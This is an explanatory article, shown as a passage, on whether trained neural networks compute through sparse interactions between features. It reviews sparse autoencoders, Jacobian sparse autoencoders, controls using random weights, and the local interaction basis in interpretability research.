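# Do trained neural networks compute through sparse interactions between features in successive layers?

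## What would sparse interaction between layers mean, and how is it measured?

A neural network computes in layers, each of which holds a list of numbers called its activations. To get the next layer's activations, the network multiplies this list by a matrix of weights and applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. The simplest common choice is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Most of the research concerns language models, which carry a vector for each token (a word or a piece of one) through alternating attention layers and MLP layers. Attention layers move information between tokens, while MLP layers process each token's vector separately.

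Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out what algorithm a trained neural network runs from its weights and activations. The weights are hard to interpret directly because nearly every number in one layer has some connection to every number in the next. Many methods in the field therefore assume that this density comes from describing the network in the wrong units, and that in the right units each variable depends on only a few variables in the layer before. Whether trained networks are like that is an empirical question, but the answer depends a good deal on what "units", "depends" and "few" mean.

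### Features and dictionaries

A neuron is a single entry in the list. Some neurons in image classifiers respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve, but many others respond to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes neurons with a clean meaning as rare in large language models. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in a layer's activation space that they treat as single variables of the computation. When several features are present, the activation vector is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by how active that feature is. It is harder to say what distinguishes a feature, such as cat, from an arbitrary mixture, such as cat plus car. Elhage and colleagues lean towards defining a feature as a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, and they admit that this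 is slightly circular.

A layer with m dimensions can hold only m perpendicular directions, but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones. A network can use this extra room if few features are active at once. Elhage and colleagues showed this by training a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were often active, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When they were absent 90 per cent of the time, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. Storing more features than dimensions in this way is called superposition. It causes interference, meaning that one active feature looks like slight activity in its neighbours. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) states the condition in terms of the number of represented features, which have to overlap once there are more than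 m.

Much of the hope for sparse interaction comes from a conjecture by Elhage and colleagues that real networks are noisy simulations of much larger, highly sparse networks, which have a neuron for every feature and no overlap between features. If they are right, the dense weights are a compressed version of a network with few connections. Their evidence is a toy network that computes absolute values in superposition, and they say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks.

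Researchers usually recover features from superposition with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to reconstruct a layer's activations. Its encoder turns the activation vector x into a much longer list of feature activations, s = φ(W_enc x + b_enc), where φ is a nonlinearity such as the ReLU. Its decoder reconstructs x as W_dec s + b_dec. Training reduces the reconstruction error while keeping most entries of s at zero, either through a penalty or by retaining only the k largest. The columns of W_dec form the dictionary, with one direction per feature. The difference between x and its reconstruction is called the error term.

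People find these features easier to interpret than neurons. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), crowdworkers rated interpretability from 0 to 100, giving random neurons a mean of 32.6 and random SAE features 52.8. Features in two of the paper's circuits scored 62.3 and 81.5. According to the paper, the choice of raters influenced these figures, but the gap between neurons and features is wide.

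A transcoder is a wide MLP that researchers train to imitate the input-output mapping of the model's own MLP, with only a few of the transcoder's hidden units active on any input. It replaces the step between two layers with one that is easier to analyze, whereas an SAE describes what a layer contains. Both methods allow for more features than dimensions. In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) explored the simpler possibility that there are no more features than dimensions, so one only has to find the right axes.

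### From features to edges

A layer's computation can be hard to understand even when each of its features is interpretable. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (Farnik, Lawson et al., 2025) compares a Python function that takes 5 arguments with one that takes 32,000. A person can reason about the first but has almost no hope of reasoning about the second, even if every argument has a sensible name. The larger number is realistic, since a layer with 1,000 dimensions and a dictionary 32 times as large has 32,000 features.

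There is some evidence that people understand a model better when each output depends on fewer features. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021) replaced the dense final layer of image and text classifiers with a sparse one that used far fewer of the same deep features for each decision. Accuracy fell only a little, and people understood the models better. But the paper imposed the sparsity on one linear layer, so the result is little evidence about whether ordinary training produces sparse connections.

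To count how many input features an output feature depends on, we need to measure the dependence between every pair. Farnik and colleagues put one SAE at the input of an MLP and another at its output. They then study the function that maps input feature activations to output feature activations by decoding the input features into a vector, running the MLP, and encoding the result. The Jacobian of this function is the matrix of its partial derivatives, evaluated on one input. Its entry J_ij is the rate at which output feature i changes with input feature j, so if J_ij is 0.5, raising feature j by 0.02 raises feature i by about 0.01.

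An influence of this kind, from one feature to another in a later layer, is an edge, and the features of several layers together with their edges form an interaction graph. The derivative is only one way to give an edge a size. For the local interaction basis, Bushnaq and colleagues used integrated gradients:

A_ij(x) = f_j(x) × (the average of ∂F_i/∂z_j as z runs in a straight line from 0 to f(x))

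Here f(x) is the list of feature activations on input x, and F is the function that computes the next layer from it. When F is linear, the size of an edge is the weight times the activation. For example, if F_1 = 3a + b and the activations are a = 2 and b = 1, the edge from a has size 6 and the edge from b has size 1, and the two add up to the output, 7. An attribution like this one measures how much of the current output a feature accounts for, whereas a derivative measures how sensitive the output is to a change in the feature, so the two can rank the same edges differently.

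Both are predictions about what an edge does, and ablation tests them. To ablate a feature, researchers set its activation to zero or to its mean and run the rest of the network. Ablating a single edge takes more care because the feature at its start must still influence everything else. Bushnaq and colleagues compute the next layer with the input feature set to zero and keep only the value of the output feature at the end of the edge. They then compute the layer normally, keep all the other values, and pass the combined list onward. Such a combination may never have occurred in training, which is a lasting concern with all experiments of this type.

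### Four claims that go by one name

The word "sparse" covers at least four claims about a network, and evidence for one of them need not be evidence for another.

Activation sparsity means that few features are active on a given input. SAEs have it by construction, and it makes most entries of the Jacobian zero. With 32,000 features on each side, the Jacobian has about a billion entries per token, but if each SAE keeps 32 active features, at most 32 × 32 = 1,024 entries, or one in a million, can be nonzero. The same limit would apply to an MLP with random weights, and all 1,024 nonzero entries could be large. Farnik and colleagues describe ordinary SAEs this way, with sparse features on either side of the MLP and a dense graph between them.

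Sparsity on one input means that few of those 1,024 edges are strong. This describes the computation, but only for a single run.

To measure sparsity for one behaviour, a researcher picks a task, such as choosing a verb form that agrees with its subject, then collects prompts that exercise the task and chooses a score. The researcher then searches for a circuit, a small set of features and edges that preserves the score when everything else is ablated. Farnik and colleagues call such methods supervised, since someone has to name the task first and nobody can list every task a language model performs. An edge can also be missing from a circuit merely because, for example, the prompts didn't exercise it or the score was too coarse to reflect its loss.

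Sparsity over all inputs means that one small, fixed set of edges is enough for any input the network may receive. The Python comparison requires this kind of sparsity, because a function has the same argument list on every call. If each call uses only 5 of 32,000 arguments, but a different 5 each time, the list is still 32,000 long.

A graph can be extremely sparse on each input and still be complete over all inputs, although a graph with few edges in total must have few on any input and for any behaviour. For example, two layers of 300 features have 90,000 possible edges between them. Suppose every input uses 90 of these, and there are a thousand kinds of input whose sets of edges do not overlap. Together, the inputs then use every edge. One could still explain each output of such a network briefly, but a full account would have to say which edges matter when, and that might be most of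 the work.

The same distinction appears in research on weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) breaks a network's weights into pieces so that each data point uses as few pieces as possible. It contrasts this with singular learning theory, a mathematical framework that measures how much freedom the weights have over the whole data distribution. The two approaches can give different results because a direction in weight space can be unused on most inputs but necessary for the rest.

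### Why the choice of basis matters

The number of zeros in a weight matrix can change without changing what the network computes. Elhage and colleagues point out that if you apply any invertible transformation to a set of word embeddings and undo it in the weights that follow, the model computes the same function in a different basis.

A layer might have two inputs, x and y, and two output units that compute 3x + y and x + 3y. Its matrix has rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), so every input affects every output. If we instead describe the inputs and outputs by their sum and difference, using the directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, the matrix becomes diagonal, with entries 4 and 2. The input sum then affects only the output sum, and likewise for the difference, so two connections remain instead of four.

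For any single linear map, the singular value decomposition (SVD) gives perpendicular axes for the inputs and for the outputs that make the matrix diagonal, so each input axis affects at most one output axis. In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) prove that their interaction basis does the equivalent for a stack of linear layers. They do not know whether it disentangles layers in general.

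A nonlinearity can undo this sparsity. If both output units have a ReLU, then on the input (1, 1) both are on, and the Jacobian is the matrix above. On the input (2, −1), the first unit receives 5 and stays on, but the second receives −1 and switches off. The second row of the Jacobian becomes zero, leaving the rows (3, 1) and (0, 0). In the sum-and-difference basis, the rows are now (2, 1) and (2, 1), so all four edges are back.

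One could instead pick axes to suit the second input. With the input directions (3, 1)/√10 and (−1, 3)/√10, and the neurons as outputs, the Jacobian at that input has a single nonzero entry. But at the first input, the Jacobian has three nonzero entries in those axes.

| Features | Jacobian rows at (1, 1), both units on | Jacobian rows at (2, −1), second unit off |
|---|---|---|
| Original inputs and neurons | (3, 1) and (1, 3) | (3, 1) and (0, 0) |
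| Sum and difference on both sides | (4, 0) and (0, 2) | (2, 1) and (2, 1) |
| Axes that suit the second input | (3.16, 0) and (1.90, 2.53) | (3.16, 0) and (0, 0) |
| Inputs redefined as 3x + y and x + 3y | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 0) and (0, 0) |

A sparse Jacobian on one input is easy to get by choosing axes for that input. The harder test is whether one fixed set of features keeps the interactions sparse on all inputs. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues say that the SVD gives the sparsest interactions for a single data point, but that their extension of it to a whole dataset is a guess they have not proven optimal.

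In the last row of the table, the input features are defined as whatever the two units compute before the ReLU, so each unit has one edge on every input. In a deeper network, doing the same for the next layer would mean redefining this layer's outputs as mixtures of the two units, and the edges into those mixtures would be dense again. The hypothesis has content because each layer's features must serve as both the outputs of one step and the inputs of the next.

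There is a theoretical reason to think that bases with sparse interactions might exist. Bushnaq and colleagues show in their paper on degeneracy how freedom to change the weights without changing the network's outputs on the training data can be used to remove edges. Suppose neuron 3 equals neuron 1 plus neuron 2 on every training example. We can add neuron 3's outgoing weights to those of the other two and set its own to zero. This removes all its edges to the next layer without changing that layer's activations on those examples. A similar change works for ReLU neurons that always switch on and off together. Singular learning theory predicts that networks which generalise well have a lot of this freedom, so one might expect many absent edges. But the proof covers exact relationships like these, which Bushnaq and colleagues do not expect to be common in real models. It also guarantees only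 that some edges vanish, so many could remain.

### Two ways to count

Farnik and colleagues measure the share of Jacobian entries whose absolute value exceeds a threshold such as 0.01. They use a threshold because nothing in an MLP forces the derivative between two active features to be exactly zero. They calculate the share out of only the k × k entries between active features, so that zeros from inactive features do not lower it, and average it over 10 million tokens.

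The share of Jacobian entries above 0.01 depends on their scale. Dividing every entry by ten lowers that share but leaves the pattern of strong and weak edges unchanged. A method that penalises large entries during training, as theirs does, might only shrink every entry in this way. To check for this, they treat the Jacobian as one long vector and compare its L_p norms, (Σ|J_ij|^p)^(1/p). The many small entries contribute more to the norm when p is small, while the few largest mainly determine it when p is large. Uniform shrinkage lowers all the norms by the same factor. If the matrix is becoming sparser, the norms for p = 1 and 2 fall while those for p = 4 and above stay roughly the same.

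A derivative also describes only the effect of small changes around one input. In the example above, the second unit has a derivative of zero at (2, −1), yet raising y from −1 to 0 switches it on. Farnik and colleagues found that most of the pairwise functions in their MLPs are close to linear, which limits this problem, and they acknowledge that a sparse Jacobian does not by itself imply a sparse graph. Because they compute the share for each token and then average, the figure measures sparsity on individual inputs, not whether the strong edges stay the same from one token to the next.

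The other measure is the number of edges that one must keep. For each pair of adjacent layers, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues rank the edges by size over a dataset, ablate them from the smallest upward, and search for the point at which performance leaves a set bound. They chose a different bound for each kind of model:

- for a small transformer that adds numbers modulo 113, at least 99.9 per cent accuracy;
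- for image classifiers trained on the CIFAR-10 dataset, accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original;
- for language models, an increase of at most 0.1 in cross-entropy loss, the average penalty for giving the true next token a low probability.

The language-model bound is loose. A rise of 0.1 in loss means that the probability of the correct token falls by roughly 10 per cent on a geometric average, and the paper calls the threshold arbitrary and useful only for comparing one basis with another. It also matters whether a study reports a count or a percentage, because a small percentage of edges can still be a large number. Two layers of 768 features (the width of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model) have about 590,000 edges between them. Keeping 10 per cent of these leaves each output feature with 77 inputs on average. That is much closer to 5 than to 32,000, but still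 too many to keep in mind at once.

This count comes nearer to sparsity over all inputs, since a single set of edges has to serve the whole dataset. But it depends on how the edges are ranked. If edge size is a poor guide to importance, the procedure removes edges the network needs and has to keep more of the others, so the true minimum may be lower than the count. Bushnaq and colleagues measure an edge's size as the root mean square of its attributions over the data, because positive and negative influences would cancel in a plain average. An edge with strength 1 on one input in 10,000 and zero elsewhere therefore has size 0.01, the same as an edge with strength 0.01 on every input. Removing the rare edge also barely changes the average loss, so a bound on that average would allow it, even if the network then gets the few inputs that relied on the edge wrong.

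## Are connections between features sparser in trained language models than in random ones?

If connections between features are as sparse in a language model with random weights as in a trained one, the sparsity must come from the data, the architecture or the measuring method rather than from training. Farnik and colleagues made this comparison with a method they call Jacobian SAEs and found fewer large derivatives in trained models than in random ones. But they counted the derivatives above fixed thresholds, so the derivatives in trained models might be smaller overall rather than concentrated in fewer connections.

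### How a Jacobian SAE works

Ordinary SAEs on an MLP's inputs and outputs learn their dictionaries separately, and their training doesn't take into account the computation between them. A Jacobian SAE is a pair of SAEs trained together, with a penalty on the derivatives of the output features with respect to the input features. The MLP's weights stay fixed, so the penalty can only change how the SAEs represent its inputs and outputs.

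The function from input features to output features has four steps, which run from right to left in this formula:

f_s = e_y ∘ f ∘ d_x ∘ τ_k

First, τ_k keeps the k largest input feature activations and sets the rest to zero. The result then passes through the decoder d_x, the MLP f and the encoder e_y, which also keeps only the k largest activations.

The first step changes the derivatives but not the activations, because the input SAE has already discarded all but k features. If an inactive input feature rises slightly above zero, it still misses the top k, so the derivative with respect to it is exactly zero. Inactive output features have zero derivatives for the same reason. This leaves only the k × k block of derivatives between active features to compute. Computing all the derivatives for a batch of 1,000 tokens would require about a trillion of them.

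The shortcut also misses edges where an input feature keeps an output feature switched off, because the derivative between them is zero however much the output depends on the input.

For an MLP with one hidden layer, the chain rule gives the whole block directly:

J = (W_enc W_2) · diag(φ′(z)) · (W_1 W_dec)

W_1 and W_2 are the MLP's weight matrices, and φ′(z) lists the slope of the nonlinearity at each hidden neuron. W_enc contains the encoder rows of the k active output features, and W_dec the decoder columns of the k active input features. An edge is therefore a sum over hidden neurons, where each term is the input feature's effect on the neuron, times the neuron's current slope, times the neuron's effect on the output feature. The calculation takes little compute. On Pythia-70m, a small open language model, training a Jacobian pair on 100 million tokens took 72 minutes, slightly more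 than twice the 33 minutes for a single ordinary SAE.

Training minimises

loss = MSE(x, x̂) + MSE(y, ŷ) + (λ/k²) Σ|J_ij|

The first two terms are the mean squared reconstruction errors for the MLP's input x and output y. The third is divided by k², so it equals λ times the average absolute derivative between active features. This L1 penalty pushes small derivatives toward zero as strongly as large ones, so the small ones tend to end up close to zero. When λ is zero, the method reduces to two ordinary SAEs.

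Rescaling the features could lower the penalty without making the connections sparser. If we double an input feature's activation and halve its decoder vector, the reconstruction stays the same but the derivative with respect to that feature halves. Farnik and colleagues prevent this by rescaling every decoder vector to length one after each training step. They also run the MLP on its real input instead of the reconstruction, because training was unstable when the second SAE depended on the output of the first.

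### What the penalty does to a trained model

Farnik and colleagues trained the pairs on 300 million tokens of text, using Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. They set k to 32 and made the dictionaries 32 or 64 times as large as the layer. They measured sparsity over 10.24 billion pairs of active features.

Jacobian SAEs had far fewer large derivatives than ordinary SAEs, but the size of the difference depended on λ. When λ was small, they behaved much like ordinary SAEs. When λ was large, their reconstructions got worse, and so did the model's predictions when those reconstructions replaced the real activations. The best compromise was near λ = 0.5 for layer 15 of Pythia-410m and near λ = 1 for layer 3 of Pythia-70m. At these settings, the Jacobian was much sparser and the model performed only slightly worse. Automatic interpretability scores were about the same as for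 ordinary SAEs.

Almost all of the damage at high λ occurred in the output dictionary, and Farnik and colleagues don't explain why. The dictionary may stop describing the parts of the output that depend on many input features, leaving them in the error term, where they have no edges. Reconstruction is only slightly worse at the best λ, which limits how much of the output can have moved there.

In layer 4 of Pythia-70m, over a million tokens, Farnik and colleagues used the L_p norms to check whether the penalty had just shrunk every derivative equally. The derivatives became slightly smaller, but most of the change came from a more uneven distribution, with a few large derivatives remaining among many small ones. There is therefore good evidence, for a single trained model, that the choice of dictionary makes a real difference to sparsity.

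One of the strongest edges in Pythia-410m connects two features that both activate just before the "'t" of a negative contraction, on tokens such as "didn" and "couldn". Its derivative reaches 0.40, almost 600 times the typical size for a pair of features in that layer. Since the two features respond to the same thing, the MLP might only be passing a signal along. Farnik and colleagues found such pairs generally interpretable, but they consider interpreting them properly a subtle problem and leave it to later work.

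Derivatives also usually predicted the effect of larger changes. Subtracting 1 from input features whose median activation was 2.5 changed the output by almost exactly the predicted amount for 97.7 per cent of 10 million pairs. In most of the exceptions, the derivative was near zero but the subtraction switched the output feature off.

### The same method on random weights

Optimising for sparse Jacobians may produce some sparsity in any network, even one without meaningful structure. Farnik and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on transformers with randomly re-initialised weights. They compared ordinary and Jacobian SAEs at layer 15 of Pythia-410m and layer 3 of Pythia-70m, using the trained and random versions of each model.

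The trained model had a smaller share of large derivatives than the random one with both kinds of SAE. The gap was small with ordinary SAEs, where Farnik and colleagues call the trained Jacobian only "somewhat more sparse", and much wider with Jacobian SAEs. The penalty used to train Jacobian SAEs also improved sparsity proportionally more in the trained model than in the random one. Farnik and colleagues show the shares in bar charts and give no percentages in the text.

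The result for ordinary SAEs is in one way easier to interpret, because nobody selected those dictionaries for sparse interactions. It suggests that the features most researchers use fit the MLP's computation only a little better than chance. The result for Jacobian SAEs is more direct evidence about whether better features exist. If the Jacobian penalty can find a dictionary that has many fewer strong edges and reconstructs the activations about as well, but can't do so in a random network, then training has probably created sparse structure for the penalty to find. This inference also requires the random model's dictionaries to reconstruct its activations about equally well, and the charts of large entries don't show whether they do.

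Farnik and colleagues conclude that a sparse computational graph "appears to be a property that LLMs learn through training". They call the finding preliminary in their introduction, but they kept the claim in the abstract of the version published at ICML 2025, a machine learning conference.

### Why a random network can look interpretable

The idea for the control came from a study by some of the same researchers, first circulated as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. In the current version, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained ordinary SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with several random versions:

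- the model's own weights from before training began;
- new Gaussian weights with the same mean and variance as each trained matrix;
- the same kind of Gaussian weights, but with the trained token embeddings left in place.

They also ran the trained model with a new random vector for every occurrence of a token. A token then has no consistent representation, so explanations of features should do no better than chance.

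To score each feature, a language model first wrote an explanation of it from examples of text that activated it. A language model then used the explanation to judge whether the highlighted tokens in other examples really activated the feature. The scores cover 100 features from each SAE. In Pythia-6.9b, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the version with inconsistent tokens scored near chance. In small models such as Pythia-70m, however, random weights scored lower than trained ones.

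The text itself may partly explain the result. Most words and topics are absent from any given passage, so the model's inputs may already consist of a few active features out of many. If an input is x = Dz, where the columns of D are feature directions and z has few nonzero entries, then a random matrix W turns it into Wx = (WD)z. The same few features are active but point in new directions, which an SAE can learn even if the network has learned nothing. Toy experiments by Heap and colleagues also suggest that random MLPs can make their inputs sparser, but they did not determine which effect matters more in transformers.

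The scores did not capture one difference between trained and random models. In later layers, the activity of features in trained models was spread over more distinct tokens, while features in random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens at any depth. Heap and colleagues take this as a sign that trained models have more abstract features, and they do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

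The algebra above also implies that a random linear layer can have an extremely sparse interaction graph while only passing features along. If the input dictionary contains the directions in D and the output dictionary contains those in WD, each output feature depends on just one input feature, apart from small effects of overlap between directions. A real MLP also has a nonlinearity, so this result does not carry over exactly, but it shows that sparse edges alone are not a sign of learned computation. Output features that combine several inputs in a meaningful way would be better evidence, and the edge between the two contraction features does not show this.

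Farnik and colleagues contrast their control with the results of Heap and colleagues, since Jacobian sparsity separates trained models from random ones where interpretability scores do not. But the scores failed to separate them most clearly at 6.9 billion parameters, and the Jacobian control used models with 70 and 410 million. At 70 million, the scores also favoured the trained model. A direct comparison would run both measures on the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

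Another control is to keep the trained network and randomise the dictionary. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that SAEs with partly random components came close to fully trained ones. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting known concepts from a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour. Measuring Jacobians with such dictionaries would also be useful. If a partly random dictionary on a trained MLP gave the same shares of large derivatives as an ordinary SAE, the small advantage of trained models would depend little on the features that SAEs learn.

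### Smaller derivatives or fewer strong ones?

Suppose a random MLP has a Jacobian with nine equal entries of 0.03. Training might divide every entry by five, or keep three and set the other six to zero. Only the second change makes the computation sparser. The table compares the number of entries above 0.01 with the squared ratio of the L1 norm to the L2 norm. This squared ratio equals the number of nonzero entries when they are all equal, and it does not depend on their scale.

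| Jacobian | Entries above 0.01 | (L1/L2)² |
|---|---|---|
| Nine entries of 0.03 | 9 | 9 |
| Nine entries of 0.006 | 0 | 9 |
| Three entries of 0.03 and six zeros | 3 | 3 |

The threshold makes the uniformly shrunken matrix look sparsest, even though every output still depends equally on every input.

A small difference in scale could even reproduce the pattern in the control. Suppose the derivatives follow a normal distribution centred on zero in both models, with a standard deviation of 0.010 in the random model and 0.008 in the trained one. About 32 per cent of the random model's entries then exceed 0.01 in magnitude, against 21 per cent of the trained model's. If the penalty halves every entry in both models, these shares fall to 4.6 and 1.2 per cent. The ratio between them grows from 1.5 to nearly 4, and the trained model's share falls by a larger factor, although the two distributions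 differ only in scale.

The L_p check shows that the real penalty does more than this in a trained model. But Farnik and colleagues used the check only to compare Jacobian SAEs with ordinary ones, not to compare trained models with random ones. They also don't specify how they drew the random weights for their control. This could matter a good deal, because Heap and colleagues found that random models that kept the original mean and variance of the weights resembled the trained model more closely than the untrained checkpoint did, especially in the size of the feature activations in larger models. They suspect that weights differ greatly in size before and after training.

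The trained and random models' Jacobians could differ in size even if their weights were equally large. In the formula for J, each hidden neuron's contribution is multiplied by the slope of the nonlinearity at that neuron, so a model with more neurons on the flat part has smaller derivatives. The size of J also depends on how the directions in W_1 line up with those in W_2, and redrawing the weights at random destroys that alignment. These effects could make the trained Jacobian either smaller or larger than the random one. If it is larger, fixed thresholds understate how much sparser the trained model is.

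The scale of the derivatives differs between the trained models. Farnik and colleagues averaged the absolute derivative for each pair of features and report a median over pairs of 0.0087 in layer 3 of Pythia-70m, 0.0045 in layer 7 of Pythia-160m and 0.0007 in layer 15 of Pythia-410m. A threshold of 0.01 is just above the median for Pythia-70m but about 15 times the median for Pythia-410m, so the share of derivatives above it is weak evidence about which of these models is sparser.

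The ratio of mean to median in the same statistics gives a rough check that does not depend on scale. If the derivatives followed a normal distribution around zero, as one might expect from a sum over many random neurons, their mean absolute value would be 1.18 times their median absolute value. Across feature pairs, the ratio is 1.5 in Pythia-70m, 1.6 in Pythia-160m and 2.8 in Pythia-410m, so the edges in these trained models are more unequal than a normal distribution would predict. But these figures cannot show how much of the inequality is due to training, because they come from Jacobian SAEs, whose penalty promotes such inequality, and there are no matching figures for random weights.

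Readers raised the problem soon after publication. One commenter on *[PAPER] Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik's February 2025 LessWrong post about the paper, suggested reporting kurtosis, which measures how much a few extreme values dominate a distribution, or the ratio of the L1 and L2 norms. Farnik agreed with much of the comment and said it would be good to report more data on trained and random models, but she did not consider that comparison one of the paper's central claims. She preferred to divide by the L4 norm or the largest entry before counting, because the L2 norm depends too much on the many small entries.

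As the same reader pointed out, dividing the whole matrix by one number still leaves a problem. If we stretch the model's activations along one output feature, all derivatives into that feature grow, although it depends on the same inputs as before. In the matrix of nine equal entries, making one row ten times larger lowers (L1/L2)² from 9 to about 4.2. Computing (L1/L2)² separately for each row would avoid this. Stretching the activations along an input feature causes a similar problem, which we can remove by multiplying each derivative by that feature's activation. Comparing trained and random models with both corrections would provide much stronger evidence than the fixed thresholds do.

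### How far the result reaches

In the post, Farnik treats the work as a test of whether mechanistic interpretability can succeed. She argues that without sparse connections, people probably cannot understand a model, and automating the research would not help. She concludes that connections are sparse, at least in MLPs, but labels this part of the post as speculative.

The shares of large derivatives are averages over individual tokens of general text, so they are evidence that connections are sparse on a single input, but not that they are sparse across all inputs. Limited evidence from Pythia-70m suggests that individual edges are fairly stable from one token to the next. The median pair has a mean absolute derivative of 0.0087, and the median standard deviation within a pair is 0.0018. But half of the pairs were active together three times or fewer in the sample, so the estimates for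 those pairs rest on very little data. Even if edges are stable, that wouldn't show how many there are in total.

Farnik and colleagues studied one MLP at a time, in models of at most 410 million parameters. They didn't cover attention layers or trace connections through a whole model. Their fast formula applies to the simple kind of MLP used in GPT-2, but most recent language models use gated MLPs, which multiply two sets of hidden activations together. Farnik and colleagues expect extending the formula to gated MLPs to be fairly easy, but it is less clear that the Jacobians would be as sparse. Another reader of *[PAPER] Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* cited evidence that transcoders work less well on gated models, and suggested that the extra flexibility of gating might make sparse mappings between inputs and outputs harder to learn.

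## Did a basis designed for sparse interactions find them?

Jacobian SAEs learn sparse connections by penalising large derivatives. In May 2024, nine months before they were published, Bushnaq and colleagues had tried to derive sparsely interacting features from a theory of why networks generalise. They tested these features, called the local interaction basis (LIB), on two toy models and two language models. Their baseline was principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which a layer's activations vary most, regardless of how later layers use them. LIB usually needed fewer edges than PCA in the small models. On GPT-2 small the difference was slight, and both bases left tens of thousands of edges between neighbouring layers.

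### Weights that make no difference

A network can usually compute the same function with many different weights. In an attention head, for instance, one pair of weight matrices affects the output only through their product, so doubling one and halving the other doesn't change the output. Bushnaq and colleagues call this degeneracy. They assume that free directions, along which the weights can move without changing the outputs, hide the network's structure. The weights must have some value along each free direction, and that value looks like part of the algorithm even though it plays no role. A description that leaves out the free directions should be simpler, possibly because it has fewer interactions.

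Singular learning theory, the reason given earlier for expecting many free directions, measures how free the weights are with the local learning coefficient. This coefficient describes how quickly the volume of good weight settings shrinks as we demand a lower loss. In the simplest case it is (N − N_free)/2, where N is the number of weights and N_free the number of free directions. For example, if a network has three weights and its loss is w₁², the other two weights are free and the coefficient is 1/2. The theory predicts that training favours solutions with a low coefficient, but it strictly applies only at a minimum of the loss and with unlimited data. Bushnaq and colleagues adapt it by considering changes in the network's outputs instead of its loss, and by ignoring changes below some noise level. They leave open how to choose that level.

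They describe three sources of free directions:

- **Dependent activations.** When neuron 3 always equals neuron 1 plus neuron 2, as in the earlier example, each neuron in the next layer adds one free direction.
- **Dependent gradients.** If later layers ignore some combination of a layer's outputs, weights that affect only that combination can change.
- **Synchronised ReLUs.** If several neurons always switch on and off together, we can mix them with each other and undo the mixing in the next layer.

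The proof that freedom can be exchanged for missing edges covers dependent activations and synchronised ReLUs, whereas LIB removes dependent activations and dependent gradients. They share only the dependent activations, so the proof gives limited support for expecting LIB's features to interact sparsely. Bushnaq and colleagues did not use the proof's construction because it is awkward to extend to dependencies that hold only approximately.

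Bushnaq and colleagues also give a heuristic argument that networks made of separate modules should have more free directions. With the loss w₁²w₂², either weight can move away from zero alone, but the loss rises if both do. Weights in modules that don't interact cannot restrict each other in this way. So if training favours solutions with more free directions, it should also favour those with few connections between modules, all else being equal. They note that it may not be, since real networks might have no modular solutions with a low loss.

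### How to compute the basis

A free direction is one along which the loss has no curvature. The curvature depends on a layer's activations and on the gradients that flow back to it. If the activations and gradients vary independently, and layers can be treated separately, the curvature splits into an average over activations and an average over gradients. We can then remove free directions with one change of axes for each average. Neither assumption is exactly true, and Bushnaq and colleagues present both as approximations.

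Bushnaq and colleagues turn this into the following procedure:

1. In each layer, centre the activations and find their principal components. Drop directions with practically no variance and rescale the others to a variance of 1, which is known as whitening.
2. Start at the last layer, where the features are just the principal components, and work backwards. For every data point, compute the Jacobian of the next layer's features with respect to this layer's whitened directions.
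3. Stack all these Jacobians into one tall matrix and find its right singular vectors. These are the eigenvectors of M, the average of JᵀJ over the data. The first is the direction to which the next layer is most sensitive overall, the second is the most influential direction perpendicular to it, and so on.
4. Drop directions that have no influence and multiply each of the others by its singular value, so that the features the next layer depends on most are the largest.

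An earlier version used Jacobians to the network's final layer instead of the next one. It took more compute and gave nearly the same results.

The edges between these features are the integrated-gradient attributions defined earlier. Bushnaq and colleagues chose them partly because they add up to the output and don't depend on how the network is written down. In practice, they skipped the integral and multiplied each activation by the derivative at its actual value. This is exact for ReLU layers, and they found it a good approximation for the smoother nonlinearity in GPT-2. In a transformer, a feature at one token can also influence later tokens through attention. Bushnaq and colleagues add up the influence from all source tokens before squaring and averaging, so positive and negative influences from different tokens can cancel and make an edge look weaker than it is.

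They then ablate edges, starting with the smallest, until performance falls outside the bounds given earlier. PCA is a useful baseline because LIB is PCA followed by a second change of axes, so any difference in the number of edges comes from the information in the Jacobians.

### Toy models

The first toy model was a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113. Such networks are known to represent numbers as waves of a few frequencies and combine them with trigonometric identities, so Bushnaq and colleagues could compare the features with a known algorithm. They trained five of these models from different random seeds, and all reached 100 per cent accuracy.

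LIB needed fewer edges than PCA across the attention layer for all five seeds. Across the MLP, it needed fewer for three seeds and more for the other two. For one seed, LIB kept 133 edges across attention and 82 across the MLP, each less than 1 per cent of the about 16,000 possible edges between two layers of 128 dimensions.

LIB was better than PCA at dropping directions that later layers don't use. Bushnaq and colleagues inspected the first 25 features between the attention layer and the MLP for each seed and counted those with incoming edges but no outgoing ones. They found 14 in the PCA basis and 3 in LIB. But LIB's features were not clearly better at isolating single frequencies. Among the ten most important features of each layer, they counted those for which a single frequency explained over 90 per cent of the variance. The counts were equal for three seeds, PCA was ahead 16 to 14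 for another, and LIB was ahead 13 to 5 for the last.

The results were more consistent for MLPs with two hidden layers of 60 neurons, trained to classify images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. LIB needed fewer edges than PCA in every layer and for all five seeds. In the model that Bushnaq and colleagues describe in detail, about 25 edges were enough between each pair of layers, although 3,600 are possible between the two hidden layers.

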